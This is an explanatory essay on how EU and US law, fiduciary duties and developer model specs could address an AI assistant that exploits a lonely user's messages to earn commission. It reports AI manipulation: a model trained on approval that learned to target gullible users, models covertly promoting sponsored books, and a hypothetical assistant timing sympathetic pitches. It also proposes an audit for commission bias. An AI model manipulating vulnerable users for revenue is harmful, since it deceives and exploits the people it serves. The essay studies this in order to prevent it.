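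Removing the influence of one person's data from a model shared by millions of people may require retraining it, which few regulators would order for a single request. A personal model like Stanford's LongNAP is easier to handle because the company can delete the entire model. But the user would then lose everything the assistant had learned about her, including the useful parts.

### When an ordinary fact reveals a sensitive one

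The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals, among other things, a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. A company needs explicit consent to use such data unless an exception applies. An assistant can often infer these facts from data that looks harmless. If the extra protection doesn't cover inferences, a company could use them without meeting this requirement.

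In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner counts as processing sensitive data. The name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests. The ethics commission published such declarations online, and they could include the name of a spouse or partner.

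Later rulings extended this protection. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court said the protection applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

The GDPR's list of sensitive data includes health but not loneliness. If the messages suggest that Layla is depressed, they probably count as health data and the company would need her explicit consent, but they probably don't if they suggest only that she would like more companionship. Labelling her "interested in social activities" wouldn't help the company avoid the consent requirement if someone could still deduce her depression from the data.

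The broad reading also has a weakness, because a month of almost anyone's messages contains clues to their health, faith or politics. The company would therefore ask Layla for explicit consent to everything when she sets up the assistant, and she would probably give it in order to use the product. The rule would then protect her only if she could refuse the sensitive uses and keep the assistant's other features.

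The Commission has been reconsidering the GDPR as a whole. A draft leaked in November 2025 would have limited the extra protection to data that directly reveals sensitive facts, undoing much of C-184/20, but the Commission's published proposal left out this limit. In 2026 the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, again listed the GDPR among the laws the Commission was revisiting, according to PL&B's *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026).

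### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at Oxford, argued in 2019 that data protection law focuses too much on the data companies collect and too little on what they infer from it. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". It would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions.

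Before making such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

- why it is acceptable to draw the inference from this data
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended use
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could challenge the inference afterwards. In Layla's case, the company would have to explain why it may read private messages for signs of loneliness, why loneliness is an acceptable basis for recommending something it earns money from, and how often its method is right.

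The reliability requirement is ambiguous. As with the summaries that mention a house move, the label "lonely" could be wrong for most of the people who get it and still help the company choose an audience. A regulator would have to decide whether a reliable label is one that is usually right or one that helps choose an audience. Measuring reliability would also mean asking a sample of users whether they are lonely, which would create more sensitive data.

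Companies object that explaining their methods would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice partly answered this objection in 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the software had used her data, and that a court or regulator should weigh any trade secrets against her rights. But the ruling concerns automated decisions with serious effects, and a recommendation to join a club probably isn't one.

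The biggest problem is that accuracy does little to prevent manipulation. If the company's method were right 95% of the time, it would pass the reliability test more easily and be better at finding lonely people to sell to. Protection would depend mostly on the requirement that the inference be acceptable for its intended use, and people disagree about what is acceptable. Still, the company would have to write down its reasons before it acts, so a regulator could examine them.

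### Using the messages for something else

Purpose limitation applies whether or not the inference is accurate or sensitive. Under the GDPR, a company judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one must consider the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the consequences for the person and any safeguards.

Layla let the assistant read her messages so that it could find things and help her reply. Using her loneliness to earn commission is a different purpose with no obvious link to the first, so the company would probably need separate consent. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice said that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent.

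The weakness is that a company can describe its purpose broadly from the start. Regulators have said that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague. But "recommending products and services that may suit you" is more specific, and if Layla agreed to that purpose, recommending the club would be compatible with it.

She could also object under the GDPR, which gives people an absolute right to stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, including related profiling. This right is useful only if she recognises the recommendation as marketing, which is hard in the middle of a sympathetic conversation.

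Strict purpose limitation would prevent some helpful suggestions, but an assistant could still make many of them by asking first. For example, it could ask the user whether she wants suggestions for meeting people, and use her messages for this only if she says yes. Her consent would not resolve the problem of the commission.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of AI influence. The bans cover systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

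Both bans also require that the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For the first ban, the technique must also noticeably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

The Commission's guidelines on these bans, published in February 2025, are not binding, but they address Layla's case almost directly. A "specific social or economic situation" can be temporary, such as unemployment or heavy debt. The guidelines exclude loneliness, because anyone can experience it and it is not specific to a social or economic situation. Under the guidelines, exploiting loneliness may still fall under the first ban.

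To apply the first ban, a regulator would have to show that the assistant used a manipulative technique. Mentioning the club once, with its price and the commission, would almost certainly be lawful. The company would face greater legal risk if the assistant waited until two in the morning, reminded Layla how few friends had replied and said nothing about free alternatives.

The guidelines don't require anyone at the company to have planned this. According to the guidelines, a system may learn to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to manipulate in this way. The law is closer here to Klenk's account of manipulation than to Noggle's, because it covers effects as well as aims.

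The harm threshold is the hardest condition to meet. The guidelines include psychological and financial harm and allow for harm that builds up over time, but €240 a year is not a significant loss for most people. If 100,000 lonely users joined because of the assistant, they would pay a total of €24 million a year, but each might lose too little to complain about. Defenders of the threshold can reply that without it the ban could apply to much ordinary advertising, with fines designed for the worst abuses. Smaller harms could be left to consumer law, which has more proportionate penalties.

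The rest of the Act offers little help. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the obligations for most chatbots as minimal, and Roeingh notes that the Act's drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

### The Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law requires a business to make its commercial intent clear, so hiding the commission from Layla would probably already be unlawful. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the main directive in this area with a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. The European Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations.

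EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the proposal article by article. Several parts bear on Layla's case:

- Article 10 would ban online interfaces designed in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would apply to every business with an online interface, and would come with a list of designs that are always illegal.
- Article 12 would ban advertisements targeted with sensitive data, such as health data, or aimed at people the business knows with reasonable certainty to be minors.
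- Article 5 would let regulators judge a practice from the position of a vulnerable person, including someone affected by a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, which describes a leaked draft, the ten designs on the list include false claims about popularity, nagging people to change a decision and fake notifications that someone has contacted them. These are crude tricks that work on anyone. An assistant that chooses a kind sentence for the right moment doesn't need them, so Layla would have to rely on the general ban.

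It is unclear how much the vulnerability test would help her. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the test because it recognises that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, not only the old or disabled. But mild loneliness may not be serious enough to impair someone's judgement. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, and that loneliness, exhaustion or money trouble may change how a person responds to commercial pressure.

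The most important omission from Article 12 is a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included this ban. Its omission is surprising because the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists the exploitation of consumers' vulnerabilities through online profiling among the problems it was asked to tackle. Without the ban, an advertiser could target Layla's loneliness if it did not count as health data and the message was not manipulative in some other way.

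Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (东方财富网, 2026), the leaked draft also covered AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people talking. Users would have a right to switch such features off.

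Domínguez de Olazábal objects that an off switch leaves users to turn these features off themselves. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Yet in its consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. Lonely people may be the least likely to switch off an assistant's warmth, whatever the default.

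The Act would treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, as Sibony and colleagues point out. A regulator could therefore act against an assistant that manipulated Layla into talking for longer, even if she never bought anything.

*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), from the industry group CCIA, complains of duplication. The complaint has merit, since the AI Act, the GDPR and consumer law could all apply to one recommendation. But the overlap hasn't produced much enforcement. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that enforcing the existing rules is too complicated and slow. Short lists of forbidden designs are easier to enforce, and the leaked draft would let the Commission extend the list without a new law.

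### American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Layla's protection there would depend on which state she lived in. The state laws below restrict different steps.

| State | Rule | Effect in Layla's case |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Companies need consent to infer sensitive facts such as a mental health condition, unless they delete the inference within 24 hours and meet other conditions | Covers depression, but probably not loneliness |
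| Washington | Health data includes facts about health inferred from other data | Similar to Colorado |
| Maryland | Companies may use sensitive data only if strictly necessary for a service the person requested | If her loneliness counts as health data, even her consent would not allow the sale |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots may not use what people write to choose or tailor advertisements for other products | Would prevent the recommendation if the assistant counts as a mental health chatbot |
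| California | Companion chatbots must not pass as human and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide | Does not restrict the recommendation |
| Texas | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intention of inciting self-harm, violence or crime | Does not apply |

The Californian and Texan rules took effect in January 2026, and Maryland's has applied to companies' use of data since April.

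Utah's law fits the case best. It bans using what a person confides in a chatbot to sell to them, and a regulator wouldn't have to prove that the person was manipulated or harmed. It also lets the chatbot recommend a licensed therapist, which preserves some of the most useful advice. But the law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would think can provide it. A general assistant with access to Layla's messages may hold more information about her than a therapy app, yet fall outside the law because its maker presents it as a tool for organising her day.

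### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers learn their clients' secrets too, so the law makes them fiduciaries, meaning they must act in the interests of the people who rely on them. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries" because users depend on them, can't see what they do with personal data and have little choice but to trust them. Under his proposal, these companies could still earn money from advertising, but they could not use what they know about users against those users.

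Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed this into a duty of loyalty for privacy law. A company would break it by using data or designing its product in a way that conflicts with the best interests of the people who trust it. They recommend adding more specific duties to this general one, including duties on how a company personalises its service and influences its users.

A duty of loyalty suits total-context assistants well because it doesn't depend on the type of data, so nobody would need to decide whether loneliness is a health condition. If an assistant recommended a club to a lonely user, a court could ask whether it would have done so if the company earned nothing from the club, and whether it mentioned a free walking group nearby. The duty would reduce the assistant's usefulness less than deletion would, because the assistant could keep its memory and go on making useful inferences.

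Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen published the best-known critique in 2019. They argue that the directors of a typical American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users. They compare a company funded by targeted advertising to a doctor who earns most of their income by letting others market things to patients. Khan and Pozen doubt that such a company can be loyal to its users without changing its business. They also fear that a vague duty would make companies look trustworthy and weaken support for stronger measures, such as breaking them up or banning some kinds of advertising.

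Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it reduces profits, so a legal duty to users would take priority. This answers the legal objection but not the practical one, because a company that earns commission on every membership always has a reason to decide that a membership is in Layla's best interests. A court would usually see only the few cases in which someone complained. The duty would be more convincing if the assistant were funded by subscriptions or if commissions were banned.

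A duty of loyalty could also make an assistant paternalistic. If a user asks for something that isn't good for them, a company worried about breaching that duty might refuse. Congress has considered bills with a duty of loyalty since 2018 but has not passed one.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Under it, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it is influencing them, it should treat this as a warning sign.

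Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and also help them find other sources.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models not to flatter users or steer them in pursuit of the model's own agenda. It also rules out treating revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal in itself. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which discourages behaviour that could increase isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant and includes an example about loneliness.

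Either document would allow an assistant to suggest the club to Layla because it might bring her closer to other people, but not to suggest it because of the commission while pretending to be neutral. These rules address the problem in this case more directly than most of the laws do, and they don't require the assistant to forget anything.

Their weakness is that the developer writes, interprets and can change them. Training doesn't guarantee that a model follows them. In the bookshop experiment, models from both companies promoted sponsored books covertly when told to. The rules also cover only what the model does, not the rest of the product. A company could place an ad for the club below an honest answer, or use another system to decide when Layla sees the ad.

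### Testing whether an assistant follows the rules

A tester could give an assistant many realistic records that differ in only two respects, whether the user seems lonely and whether the company earns a commission from the club. The results might look like this:

| | Recommends the club without a commission | Recommends the club with a commission |
|---|---|---|
| User seems lonely | 15% | 40% |
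| User does not seem lonely | 5% | 10% |

Recommending the club more often to lonely people is reasonable, since they are more likely to benefit, but the commission should make no difference. Here it raises the recommendation rate by 5 percentage points for other users and 25 for lonely ones, so the assistant is biased towards the sale, and more so with vulnerable people. With 1,000 conversations of each kind, the 20-point difference between these effects would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

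The tester should also read the answers, because an assistant could recommend the club equally often with or without a commission but leave out its drawbacks when there is one. The records need to be realistic too, since standard tests missed the targeting of gullible users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

This test works if the assistant learns about the commission from its instructions. If the company trained the model on past sales, the bias may remain even after the tester removes the commission. The company would have to compare the model with a version that had no such training, which outsiders can't do without the company's help. A law could require companies to run this comparison and give regulators the results.

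Dependence is harder to test. Roeingh describes a companion that tells a lonely child it missed them, promises always to be there and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. Each message may look harmless, but over months the child may start to rely on the companion instead of other people. The KIDS Act would require companies to assess such risks before release and, except for the smallest firms, to monitor them afterwards. For an assistant like Layla's, a long trial comparing versions with and without memory could also track how often users see their friends.
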